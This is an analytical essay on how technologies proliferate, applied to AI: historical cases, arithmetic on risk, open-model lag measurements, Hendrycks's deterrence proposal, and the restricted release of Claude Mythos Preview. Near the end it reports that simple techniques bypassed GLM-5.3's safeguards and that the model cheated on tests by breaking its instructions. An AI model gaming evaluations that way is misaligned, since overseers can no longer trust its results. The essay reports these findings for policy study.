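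Aircraft carriers demand a lot of both. The Royal Navy invented the carrier in 1918 but at first valued it mainly for launching planes that spotted targets for battleships, because its admirals had built their careers on battleships. The American and Japanese navies were less attached to the battleship and used the carrier as a floating airfield. Horowitz writes in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) that the Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed, and that China, after twenty years of work, was only starting to become competent.

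Most countries never tried to acquire aircraft carriers. They bought submarines and anti-ship missiles, which can threaten a carrier without matching it. This limits Dafoe's argument that competition forces states to adopt what their rivals have, because competition forces states to respond but not necessarily by copying.

Nuclear weapons require a lot of money but little reorganisation. Even a crude bomb gives its owner enormous power, and a government can spread the cost over many years. Horowitz expects the cost to fall as information spreads and more scientists gain nuclear experience, so his theory allows for new nuclear states.

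He also applies the theory to terrorist groups. Suicide bombing is cheap, but a group has to accept the loss of trained members and find people willing to die. Older groups with a record of success, such as the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA, did not adopt it, while al-Qaeda did. He used a group's age to measure its ability to change, but critics writing for H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, think its size would be a better measure.

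A larger difficulty with using the theory to make predictions is that it is hard to know whether an organisation can change until it has tried, whereas money is easier to measure in advance. Horowitz warns that explanations based on a military's culture can be circular. If we call a navy rigid because it failed to adopt the aircraft carrier, we can't then use its rigidity to explain the failure.

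In the 2018 article, Horowitz considers two ways AI might spread among armed forces. If military uses stay close to commercial ones, many countries could follow quickly, because companies spread the technology in search of profit, as they did with railways. If the most important uses come from military research, or if only the richest countries can afford the computing, the leaders will keep their advantage. He notes that training a system takes costly hardware, while running a finished one takes far less.

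Events since then have supported parts of both. Most governments now can't afford the largest AI training runs, but any government can download a good model. By Horowitz's account, a government that does so has barely begun to adopt the technology. In the mid-nineteenth century, every country in Europe gained access to railways, rifles and the telegraph at about the same time, but Prussia was the first to combine them to move and concentrate an army quickly.

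### Technologies open to private users

Audrey Kurth Cronin, who studies terrorism, wrote about private users in *Power to the People* (2020). She divides periods of invention into closed and open ones, according to *Roundtable XII-14* (Law, Avant and colleagues, 2021). In a closed period, governments or other elites restrict access to new technology, as they did with radar, battleships and nuclear weapons. In an open one, the public can buy, use, pass on and repurpose it. She expects violent groups to take up technologies that are accessible, cheap, portable and simple to use.

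Dynamite is one of her main cases. Alfred Nobel wanted an explosive for industry that was safer than nitroglycerine. He patented it and built factories around the world, but imitators soon sold as many as 125 varieties. Governments were slow to regulate it because railways and mines depended on it. Armies found it too unstable for the long-range artillery they wanted. It was more useful to Russian revolutionaries, Irish nationalists and anarchists, who made small bombs with it.

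The Soviet army adopted the AK-47 rifle in 1948, and Stalin guarded it so closely that he did not supply it to North Korea during the Korean War. His successor, Khrushchev, used it to win allies and earn money. Within a few years, factories in China, Egypt, Poland and East Germany were producing it, and Yugoslavia reverse-engineered it. The rifle therefore reached rebels largely because a government chose to share it with other governments, so a technology that spreads only to friendly states may not stay with them.

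Cronin cites a study in which rebels won 34.9% of the wars it covered between 1900 and 1949 and 55% of those after 1950. She thinks the Kalashnikov explains only part of the increase. How much is unclear, because colonial empires were collapsing in the same decades and both superpowers were arming rebels.

Cronin (2020) argues in *Technology and Strategic Surprise* that the closest precedent for the digital age is the late nineteenth century, when tinkerers invented the radio and the aeroplane, rather than the twentieth, when governments built the atomic bomb. Her present-day example is small drones. Students at the University of Virginia printed one that an Android phone could navigate, in about thirty hours for under $2,500. Hezbollah, Hamas and Islamic State have all used hobby drones or started their own drone programmes.

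Deborah Avant, one of the reviewers, doubts Cronin's remedy, which is mostly more regulation by democratic states. She thinks Cronin assumes that state power usually manages violence well, although new technology also helps governments do harm. Avant also points out that low prices and ease of use attract terrorists and everyone else alike, so a rule aimed at terrorists can easily hurt other users. This is a good objection to careless regulation, but it doesn't affect Cronin's account of how dynamite spread.

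Horowitz and Cronin disagree less than their examples suggest. Both think a profitable civilian market speeds up the spread of a technology. Horowitz mostly studied innovations that only an organisation can use, while Cronin mostly studied ones that a few people can use. Anyone borrowing a precedent from either has to ask first how many people it takes to use the technology in question.

### A private group with money and scientists

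Getting hold of a technology doesn't guarantee that a group can kill large numbers of people with it. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had a large fortune, thousands of members, and recruits with university training in chemistry and biology. It tried for years to make biological weapons and, as far as anyone knows, killed nobody with them. It did make a nerve agent, sarin, which it released on the Tokyo underground in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring over 5,000. Its leader, who preached that a final war was coming, wanted weapons that would kill far more people.

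Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, treat the attack as a sign of what determined people can do "with limited expertise". That is fair if they mean experience of making weapons, but few private groups have had more money or better-educated members. The cult's record also suggests, more reassuringly, that money, published science and clever recruits are not enough to make a working weapon of mass destruction. Much of what the cult lacked was probably the tacit knowledge that MacKenzie and Spinardi found in the nuclear laboratories.

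It therefore matters whether AI could supply what was missing. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that with AI's help a similar group could do much more damage, and report that some leading systems without safeguards already beat experts on many virology tests. Answering test questions is different from working in a laboratory, where a beginner may not notice what went wrong. But a system that can look at a failed experiment and suggest the cause would provide some of the help that once came only from an experienced colleague.

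### Nine holders and a million holders

How much the number of holders matters is partly a question of arithmetic. Suppose *N* holders each have a chance *p* of misusing a technology in a given year, and that they act independently. The chance that at least one of them misuses it is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

If nine actors hold a technology, as many as there are nuclear-armed states, and each independently has a 0.1% chance of misusing it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 0.9%. If a million actors hold it and each has a one-in-a-million chance, the chance that at least one misuses it that year is about 63%. Each of the million is a thousand times less likely to misuse it than each of the nine, but there are about 111,000 times as many of them. For the million to be as safe as the nine, each would need a yearly chance of misuse of about nine in a billion.

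These inputs are invented. The formula also makes assumptions that are probably false, and the result for the million is much more sensitive to them.

| Assumption | Nine holders | A million holders |
|---|---|---|
| Holders act independently | 0.9% | 63% |
| Independent, over ten years | 8.6% | More than 99.99% |
| Holders all misuse it together or not at all | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| Only a 10% chance that the technology works for amateurs at all, with the same average risk | 0.9% | 10% |

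The last row shows the most realistic kind of dependence. Nobody may know yet whether amateurs can make a weapon with the help of some tool. Suppose there is a 10% chance that they can, in which case each of the million amateurs has a one in 100,000 chance of misusing it each year, and otherwise the chance is zero. Each amateur's average chance is still one in a million, but the chance of any misuse in a given year falls from 63% to 10%, because all the amateurs succeed or fail for the same reason.

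The calculation also counts every misuse as equally harmful. The nine holders produce an average of 0.009 misuses a year and the million produce one, so the nine states are the greater danger if a state's misuse does more than about 111 times as much harm as an individual's. A nuclear war could kill millions, and Aum killed 13 people on the underground. If a million people had a technology only as dangerous as a nerve agent in untrained hands, tragedies would be frequent, while a few more nuclear states might mean a rare catastrophe. People who fear engineered pathogens worry that an individual could do as much harm as a state, in which case the number of holders matters most.

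An average risk of one in a million may come entirely from ten people in a million, each with a 10% chance of misusing the technology, while the others would never do it. The chance that at least one person misuses it is then 65%, almost the same as if everyone carried an equal risk. If a company could identify and refuse nine of the ten, that chance would fall to 10%. Refusing nine-tenths of the public at random would reduce it about as much, but would also deny the technology to about 900,000 harmless people.

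### Using, downloading, running and training a model

A million people can "have" an AI model in several ways, and the developer keeps very different amounts of control over each.

| Form of access | Who can get it | What others can still do to stop misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Use through a company's service | Anyone the company accepts as a customer | The company can refuse requests, check identities, close accounts and change the model |
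| Downloading an open-weight model | Anyone with enough disk space | The developer can do nothing about existing copies |
| Running the downloaded model | Anyone with a good computer if the model is small, or with rented data-centre chips if it is large | A company that rents out the chips can refuse a customer |
| Training a comparable model | Companies and states with large budgets, many chips and skilled staff | Governments can control chip sales and inspect data centres |

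Jennifer Spindel, another of Cronin's reviewers, noticed a similar difference between old and new weapons. Nobel had no way of following a stick of dynamite after he sold it. Drones from the Chinese company DJI sent location data to the manufacturer each time they took off, and the US military stopped using them in 2017. A company that offers an AI model as a service also stays involved for as long as people use it, but it has no way of following a model that people download.

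The table also shows why the number of chatbot users is a poor measure of proliferation. More than a billion people use AI, but hardly any of them have a downloaded model that would keep working if the companies switched off their servers.

### What people can run at home

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best AI performance reaches ordinary computers in 6 to 12 months. It compared leading models with open-weight ones small enough to run on a single top-of-the-range gaming graphics card, which cost under $2,500. For example, LG's EXAONE 4.0, from July 2025, scored 74% on a set of difficult science questions, close to the 75% that OpenAI's o1 scored in December 2024. Epoch AI warned that the delay in real use may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models to particular tests.

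Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which lists the group's research up to late October 2026, has newer estimates for open models of any size, including an average lag of four months in May, but none for home machines. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) tracks improvement on a laptop, but not how far the laptop lagged behind the best systems. It reports that the best open model that would run on the most expensive MacBook Pro scored 10 on a general index of ability in May 2024 and 47 in May 2026, although the laptop's memory stayed at 128 gigabytes. The article calls this a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months. Points on a test index aren't units of intelligence, so the doubling means little, but the improvement on unchanged hardware is large.

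The strongest open models are now too large to run on home computers. According to the investor Tunguz (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters, almost 90 times as many as EXAONE 4.0. Its parameters take up about 1.4 terabytes even in a compact format. A gaming card like the one Epoch AI used has 32 gigabytes of memory, so just holding the model would take more than forty of them. Thunder Compute, which rents out graphics chips and so has a financial interest in the answer, says running K3 on consumer hardware is not feasible. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for serving customers, though one person would need fewer.

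In 2025 it was roughly true, at least on tests, that anyone could run an open model as good as the previous year's best, but it is false that anyone can run the best open model at home. An individual can still download K3 onto a cheap disk and rent the chips to run it, but the rental company could then identify that customer and refuse service. This control would be absent if the model ran on a gaming card at home.

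The delay before an ability reaches home machines may also depend on the ability. Tunguz wrote in April 2026 that people can run a model on a laptop that performs similarly to the leading models three to four months after those models reach that level, but he relied on a test of short programming problems. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) assigns that test to the period before 2025 and judges current models on much longer tasks. By that measure, the open model GLM-5.2 overtook OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which dates from December 2025. In a 2026 talk, *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman forecast that a single gaming card would run a model of GLM-5.2's class in roughly 18 months. If he is right, GPT-5.2's level on long tasks will take about two years to reach a home computer, at least twice as long as Epoch AI's estimate for 2025. This is one practitioner's guess, but it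 is a reason not to assume that a chatbot with expert knowledge and an AI hacker that works alone for days would reach home computers after the same delay.

### Deterring states and denying terrorists

Hendrycks and colleagues base their strategy on who receives the technology. They want to deter powerful states and keep dangerous AI away from what they call rogue actors, meaning terrorists and small pariah states. Deterrence influences a state's intentions because its leaders have something to lose and rivals know where to find them. Terrorists are less predictable, so the aim there is to limit their capabilities.

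Hendrycks and colleagues propose a counterpart to nuclear deterrence for states, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They argue that if one state tries to gain a decisive lead through AI, its rivals will fear that it will either dominate them or lose control of the system, so they will threaten to sabotage the project. A rival might start by spying, then secretly corrupt the training, then attack the power or cooling of the data centre, and as a last resort bomb the building. Because no state could protect a giant project against all of this, each would expect an attempt at dominance to fail. Hendrycks and colleagues think this situation largely exists already, and they want states to make it more stable by putting data centres far from cities and agreeing on inspections.

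The comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest on what triggers a response. A missile launch is a definite event, but a training run gets gradually closer to something a rival might fear, and the two governments may disagree about how close it is. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves acknowledge that defining the thresholds for escalation has no neat solution. The strategy also relies on large, visible targets, so it will be harder to carry out if better methods let a state do the same work with far fewer chips.

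To keep rogue actors from misusing AI, Hendrycks and colleagues propose controls at three points. Governments would license sales of advanced chips and track the chips, which could check their own location and shut down if smuggled abroad. AI companies would guard their models' parameters against theft and leaks. Companies that sell access would train their models to refuse dangerous requests, filter inputs and outputs, and check who their customers are, so that a virologist with a good reason could get help that an anonymous user could not. Developers would also be presumed liable for part of the damage if someone used their systems to cause serious harm.

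They don't try to keep models from rival superpowers. They argue that security good enough to stop the best foreign spies would take years and would drive out the Chinese researchers on whom American companies depend. If China stole a leading American model, their non-proliferation policy could still be working, so a sceptic can't cite such a theft as proof that non-proliferation is hopeless. The policy would have failed if the same parameters appeared on a public website, because anyone could copy them.

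### Whether denial requires surveillance

Keeping AI from individuals seems to mean watching them, just as keeping it from states means watching states. Once a dangerous model runs on a gaming graphics card, a government that wanted to prevent its use would have to know what people do on their own computers. Few democracies would accept that, and a government able to monitor people this way could use the same powers against its opponents.

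Watching everyone would also work badly. If ten of the million holders were dangerous, a monitoring system that caught nine of them and wrongly flagged only 1% of the rest would flag about 10,000 innocent people. Investigating everyone flagged would intrude on all those innocent people, and the police might still miss the nine, because fewer than one in a thousand of the people they investigated would be dangerous.

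The problem will grow as a given level of capability gets cheaper, for the reason Toner gave. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, warns that too much regulation can also concentrate power, and recommends overseeing decentralized computing in ways that protect privacy.

Hendrycks and colleagues can reply that their controls fall mostly on chip makers, data centres and AI companies, which have little claim to privacy. Identity checks for powerful services resemble those banks already carry out. They also propose an international ban on releasing the parameters of any model as capable as an expert virologist. If governments enforced this ban, there would be no dangerous copies in people's homes to search for.

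This answers the objection only while the dangerous ability stays out of public hands. The ban has to hold in every country with a company able to train such a model, since a single release would make the ability public. After a release, or once training a comparable model is cheap, stopping individuals from using the ability requires much more intrusive measures. The objection is therefore weak against checks on customers of a leading AI service, but strong against a plan to keep an ability from the public forever. Hendrycks and colleagues call non-proliferation a temporary measure against misuse, which would give governments time to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment.

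## Comparing the speed of spread with the speed of safeguards

Hendrycks and colleagues hope that non-proliferation can give governments enough time to prepare for dangerous AI. It can do so only if the preparations are finished before the technology spreads, so we need to estimate how long each will take. Someone who says only that dangerous AI "will spread eventually" has estimated neither.

### Arrival and readiness

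Three dates matter for any capability and any recipient. First appearance is when somebody first has the capability, and arrival is when the recipient gets it. Readiness is when safeguards, such as repaired software, screening, law and medical defences, are good enough that the recipient can do only tolerable harm with the capability. Spread is faster than safeguards only if arrival comes before readiness.

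A technology's eventual spread can turn out well or badly, depending partly on whether safeguards arrive in time. Cars reached the public decades before seatbelts did, and many people died in between. Colour copiers later threatened to let any office worker forge banknotes, but the United States began adding a security thread and tiny print to its notes in 1990 because officials expected good copiers to become common. Nearly everyone can now use a colour copier, and some people do forge notes with one, but paper money has survived.

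The dates also depend on who obtains the model. A foreign intelligence service might steal it within days of its first appearance, while an amateur has to wait until somebody publishes an equally capable one. A bank may be able to defend itself against the amateur years before it can do so against the intelligence service.

Suppose an AI company builds a model with a dangerous capability. Criminals will have an equally capable model six months later, and defenders need nine months to protect themselves. If the defenders start when the capability first appears, they will be exposed for three months. They would be exposed for only one month if forecasters warned them two months before the capability appeared and they started then, or if restrictions held the criminals back for two months longer.

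| | Arrival | Readiness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither measure | Month 6 | Month 9 | Exposed for three months |
| Two months' earlier warning | Month 6 | Month 7 | Exposed for one month |
| Two months' delay | Month 8 | Month 9 | Exposed for one month |
| Both | Month 8 | Month 7 | Ready with a month to spare |

In general, the number of months of exposure is

(*w* − *e*) − (*s* + *d*),

where *w* is the months of work defenders need, *e* is the months of early warning, *s* is how long the spread takes without restrictions, and *d* is the delay that restrictions add. A negative result means that defenders are ready in time. With both measures it is (9 − 2) − (6 + 2), or −1.

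In this formula, a month of warning reduces exposure as much as a month of delay, provided defenders use that month to do the work. Neither measure stops the spread, and neither is enough alone. The plan is also fragile. If the criminals catch up in four months instead of six, defenders will be exposed for a month despite both measures. If the work takes three years, the four months gained from both measures only cut the exposure from 30 months to 26.

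### How long countries took to adopt past technologies

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) studied the spread of 15 technologies, from steamships to the internet, in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, though this lag varied a great deal between technologies and between countries. The lag was also about four years shorter, on average, for each decade later a technology was invented, a trend that began long before computers.

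The 45 years end when a country starts to use a technology, and ordinary people there often waited much longer to benefit. Few countries recorded their first use, so Comin and Hobijn inferred the date from how use grew afterwards.

Extending this trend would not give a reliable forecast of how AI will spread. If the lag kept shrinking by four years a decade, it would soon fall below zero, which is impossible. The trend also describes adoption by whole countries. A country that adopts electricity has to build power stations and train engineers, which has little in common with a criminal downloading a file.

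Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a similar argument about organisations in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, because people and institutions change slowly even when technology improves quickly. Factory owners took about forty years to get much benefit from electricity, because they had to rebuild their factories around it. In work where mistakes can cause serious harm, such as medicine, safety rules slow adoption further.

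Attackers can start using a technology before most organisations do, so slow adoption by organisations doesn't necessarily give safeguards decades to catch up. A hospital that wants to use AI has to check that it works on its own patients, train staff and satisfy regulators and insurers. A criminal needs only a tool that works some of the time, and loses little when it fails. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos, of the AI safety organisation SaferAI, says that a ransomware crew changes tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

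The historical lags may therefore be better evidence of how soon organisations will be ready for a technology than of how soon it will arrive. Hospitals, water companies and local councils have to adopt the safeguards, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations like these to be slow. If they are right, we have less reason to worry about sudden mass unemployment but more reason to worry about security.

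The objection has limits, since criminals have organisations too. A ransomware gang has to negotiate with victims and launder the money, and a better hacking tool doesn't help with either. Aum Shinrikyo had money and scientists and still failed for years. Narayanan and Kapoor also want most defences against misuse to be outside the model, for instance in email filters, which a few companies can update for millions of people at once.

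### The adaptation buffer

Toner thinks governments should plan around the "adaptation buffer", which begins when people can clearly foresee a capability, or when somebody first demonstrates it, and ends when the capability becomes widely available. In the worked example, defenders need nine months. The buffer lasts six months with neither measure and ten months with both, so it is long enough with both but not with neither.

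She proposes lengthening this period at both ends. Better forecasting would start it earlier, and she approves of AI companies running trials to measure how much their models help people make biological weapons. Limited restrictions would end it later, and she wants developers to keep delaying open versions of new frontier models for months or years. She rejects only attempts to stop the spread indefinitely.

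Toner's suggestions for using the time include teaching the operators of power and water systems about likely attacks, building new defensive tools with the best available models, and planning how an economy would recover from a major cyberattack. Against engineered diseases, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for outbreaks, and developing vaccines that work against many pathogens. She says she is an expert in neither field and offers these only as a sketch. Most of these measures do not involve AI, so they would still help if the forecast about AI is wrong.

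Toner thought one buffer had already begun when she wrote. OpenAI had reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in making known biological threats, and she considered that forecast clear enough to start work.

She also describes how the approach could fail. AI might improve so fast that several threats arrive at once, along with economic and political upheaval. Operators of critical infrastructure might find their security much harder to overhaul than expected. Or somebody might discover a technique that suddenly makes existing models much better at hacking, which would leave almost no buffer because attackers would already have the models and would need only to learn the technique.

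One reply is that defenders will always have better AI than attackers, since the best models spread last. Toner thinks this advantage will be enough in some cases but not all, because somebody still has to turn a good model into a defence. For example, a power company with old control equipment doesn't become safer on the day a better model comes out.

### Reducing harm after a capability has spread

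*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives a more systematic account of what safeguards can do. It describes a chain of five steps, in which somebody develops a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it harmfully, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Most proposals for managing AI act on the first two steps. Adaptation acts on the other three, and the paper defines it as reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of spread.

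Their running example is a criminal who uses AI to write convincing personal emails that trick a company's staff into giving up secrets, which the criminal then sells abroad.

| Step | What people can do about it | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Decline to build the capability, or train the model to refuse | The model won't write deceptive emails |
| Spread | Release in stages, close accounts | The developer bans the criminal |
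| Harmful use | Avoidance: make the act harder or punish it | The company hides its staff's contact details |
| Initial harm | Defence: make the act less likely to succeed | Staff learn to spot the emails, and few of them can open secret files |
| Wider effects | Remedy: limit the damage afterwards | False documents on the company's servers mislead the buyer |

The safeguards in the first two rows fail against a criminal who has already downloaded a capable model, while the last three don't depend on controlling the model. Bernardi and colleagues compare this difference to climate policy, where some money goes to cutting emissions and some to coping with a warmer world. They cite an OECD estimate that about 27% goes to coping. For attacks on power or water systems, they suggest catching intrusions early, sharing information between operators, and keeping spare equipment and repair plans ready.

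People often adapt on their own, but usually faster when somebody organises the effort. Pedestrian deaths fell in Britain partly because people grew more careful and partly because governments set speed limits and ran road safety campaigns.

The table also helps estimate the readiness date, because the safeguards it lists take different amounts of time. A company can train its staff in a few weeks, but a grid operator may wait years for a spare transformer. If the buffer is only six months, it makes sense to put the quick safeguards in place first and order the slow ones at once. Readiness may mean only that a town gets its water back a day after an attack instead of a month, and will seldom mean that attacks fail.

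### How far open models trail closed ones

For AI, the most useful measure of how fast a capability spreads is the lag between the best closed models and the open-weight models that match them. The release of a matching open-weight model roughly marks when any competent group can get that level of ability without permission.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested the cyber abilities of AI models since 2023. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, covers GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which were then both candidates for the best open model. For each, AISI looked for earlier closed models that did about equally well and counted the months between the release dates.

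AISI tested the models in two ways. It first gave them 70 short tasks on particular skills, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher, with five attempts per model at each task. AISI classed 18 of the tasks as suitable for someone technical with little security experience, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner and 8 for an expert with ten or more years of experience. It also built simulated networks in which a model had to carry out a whole attack by itself. The main one imitates a company with about 20 machines, and the attack involves 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert around 20 hours. Each model had ten runs at it.

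On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier at all four levels of difficulty, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. On the simulated company, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released just under seven months before it, while V4-Pro did worse than a closed model from seven months earlier that had not been the best even then. AISI put the lag at four to seven months. Its internal tests had found a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

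The open models were also cheaper at their makers' advertised prices. A full-length run at the simulated company cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for V4-Pro. AISI ran the open models through other suppliers, so its actual costs may have differed. The open models' safeguards hardly hindered the tests.

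The study has several limits, most of which AISI points out. The simulated networks had no human defenders or alarms, so a model could make mistakes without being detected. AISI had few of these networks and treats the seven-month figure as weaker evidence than the four-month one. It also made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The results cover only cyber abilities and don't show how soon open models could help with biology. AISI also warned that it couldn't predict from its figures whether open models would match two recent closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had made some of the largest jumps it had seen.

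Other groups have measured the lag differently. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, combines scores from many tests into one index. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, assessed GLM-5.2 with its own tests. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used an Epoch AI index of only cyber tests to assess GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model.

| Measured by | Ability | Open models | Lag |
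|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests | Cyber | Released January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | The best at each date | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | The best since January 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
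| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly | The best at that date | About 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

All the figures fall between three and ten months, so it is probably a mistake to plan safeguards on the assumption that the public won't have today's best abilities for several years. The table doesn't support a much more precise conclusion. AISI found that the cyber lag had narrowed, but Barry's later estimate is at the top of AISI's new range. Epoch AI's lag in general ability grew slightly. CAISI found GLM-5.2 further behind in general ability than in cyber, while Epoch AI's figures suggest the opposite for open models as a group. The groups used different tests on different models, so these results don't show a clear trend.

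The lags measure the time between public releases, which is not always the interval that matters to defenders. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* points out that American companies often take months to release a finished model, and that Chinese companies use that time to improve theirs. A capability may therefore exist months before its release. That gives defenders more time only if the company tells them about the capability or lets them use the model.

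Matching a capability can also mean several things. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed the whole attack on the simulated company in one run out of ten, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32, and the most capable American models reached between 28 and 29. Whether the capability had arrived depends on whether one success in ten is enough for the attacker. It may be enough in a simulation without alarms, where the attacker loses only time in the nine failed runs. A company that watches its network would probably detect the attacker during one of them.

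### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

The lag has already mattered once, when a company tried to use it. In early 2026, Anthropic's models became good at finding security flaws in software. In March, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) reported in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high-severity, almost a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws it fixed in 2025. The model was much worse at turning flaws into attacks, which gave defenders the advantage. Ben Asher and colleagues expected that advantage to end before long and urged developers to strengthen their software while it lasted.

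In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks without human help. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimated that its ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% range of three to thirteen months. Someone extending the trend would have expected that level around November. A jump like this leaves less time to prepare safeguards before a capability first appears, however long it then takes to spread.

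Anthropic gave access to the model to selected organisations that maintain important software, rather than putting it on general sale, so that they could find and repair flaws before criminals had anything similar. The programme was called Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), reports that these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities.

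Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it, so Mozilla's own figures, which count repairs, are more informative. Its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs in a typical month of 2025, 60 to 70 in each of February and March 2026, and 423 in April. Mythos Preview found 271 of the April bugs, all fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of them high-severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. A high-severity bug is one that ordinary behaviour, such as visiting a web page, can trigger. Firefox has several layers of defence, so an attacker would usually need more than one such bug to take over a computer.

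Mozilla could work this fast partly because it had started early. After Anthropic sent it the first reports in February, Mozilla built a system that used models anyone could buy to find, check and sort bugs. When Mythos Preview arrived, Mozilla only had to swap in the new model. The repairs still took a lot of human work, and over 100 people contributed code. A volunteer project with one maintainer would have needed far longer to fix the same number of bugs.

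It is harder to say how much the restricted release achieved overall. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations recorded 142% more serious vulnerabilities in April than the 2025 level, and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million of free use, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily audited data-transfer program, had already checked it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Defenders who had made good use of earlier models apparently gained less from the head start.

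Elsewhere, the warnings led to less preparation. In June, the leaders of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, said AI was only months away from dramatically speeding up cyber threats. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that political infighting in Washington and confusion about how to measure AI risk were slowing preparations. In the worked example, this would be an early warning that left the readiness date unchanged.

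### GLM-5.3 and the two-week delay

In August 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had deliberately trained to find security flaws. The company said the model was so good at this that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safety controls. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that selected security partners got access during that time. Z.ai released the weights before the end of the month, less than five months after Mythos Preview. It admitted it would have no control over how people changed or used the model afterwards.

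Two weeks is short compared with the months defenders needed after April. Even Mozilla, with its system already running, hadn't found all the bugs in Firefox when it published its figures. But Z.ai's partners may have learned something useful in that time, and a company that delays a release for safety reasons has accepted that it can delay one for longer.

An open release also helps some defenders get ready sooner. Project Glasswing served only the organisations Anthropic chose, while anybody can use GLM-5.3 to check their own software. Z.ai offered to scan open-source projects and claimed its models had found more than 2,400 flaws. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, said it had used the earlier GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after American models refused to help. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos thinks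 this is overstated, for the reason he gave about hospitals.

Fasano and colleagues tested the controls that Z.ai had strengthened. Simple techniques bypassed them 64% to 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in this result, but AISI also found that GLM-5.2's safeguards hardly hindered its work. Stronger controls would have made a limited difference, because people who run a model on their own machines can remove them.

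Z.ai's own scores make GLM-5.3 look closer to the frontier than independent measurements do. On CyberGym, a test of confirming known flaws in software, Z.ai reported 84.5%, the best score of any model. Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, had 83.8%, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. But Epoch AI had judged two months earlier that the best models were already close to the highest achievable score on CyberGym, partly because some of its questions are flawed, so a lead of less than one point is almost no evidence that GLM-5.3 is more capable.

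Z.ai's results on ExploitBench, a harder test of developing attacks, fit the independent evaluations better. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, more than twice GLM-5.2's score but well below Claude Mythos 5's 78.0%. Z.ai's figures for two older open models, 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and 32.2% for Kimi K3, agree with the 24% and 32% that UK AISI and CAISI measured. Z.ai seems to have reported its numbers honestly, but its choice of which one to emphasise was misleading. Test scores can also mislead when a model takes shortcuts. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the security company Irregular caught GLM-5.3 breaking its instructions in some tests.

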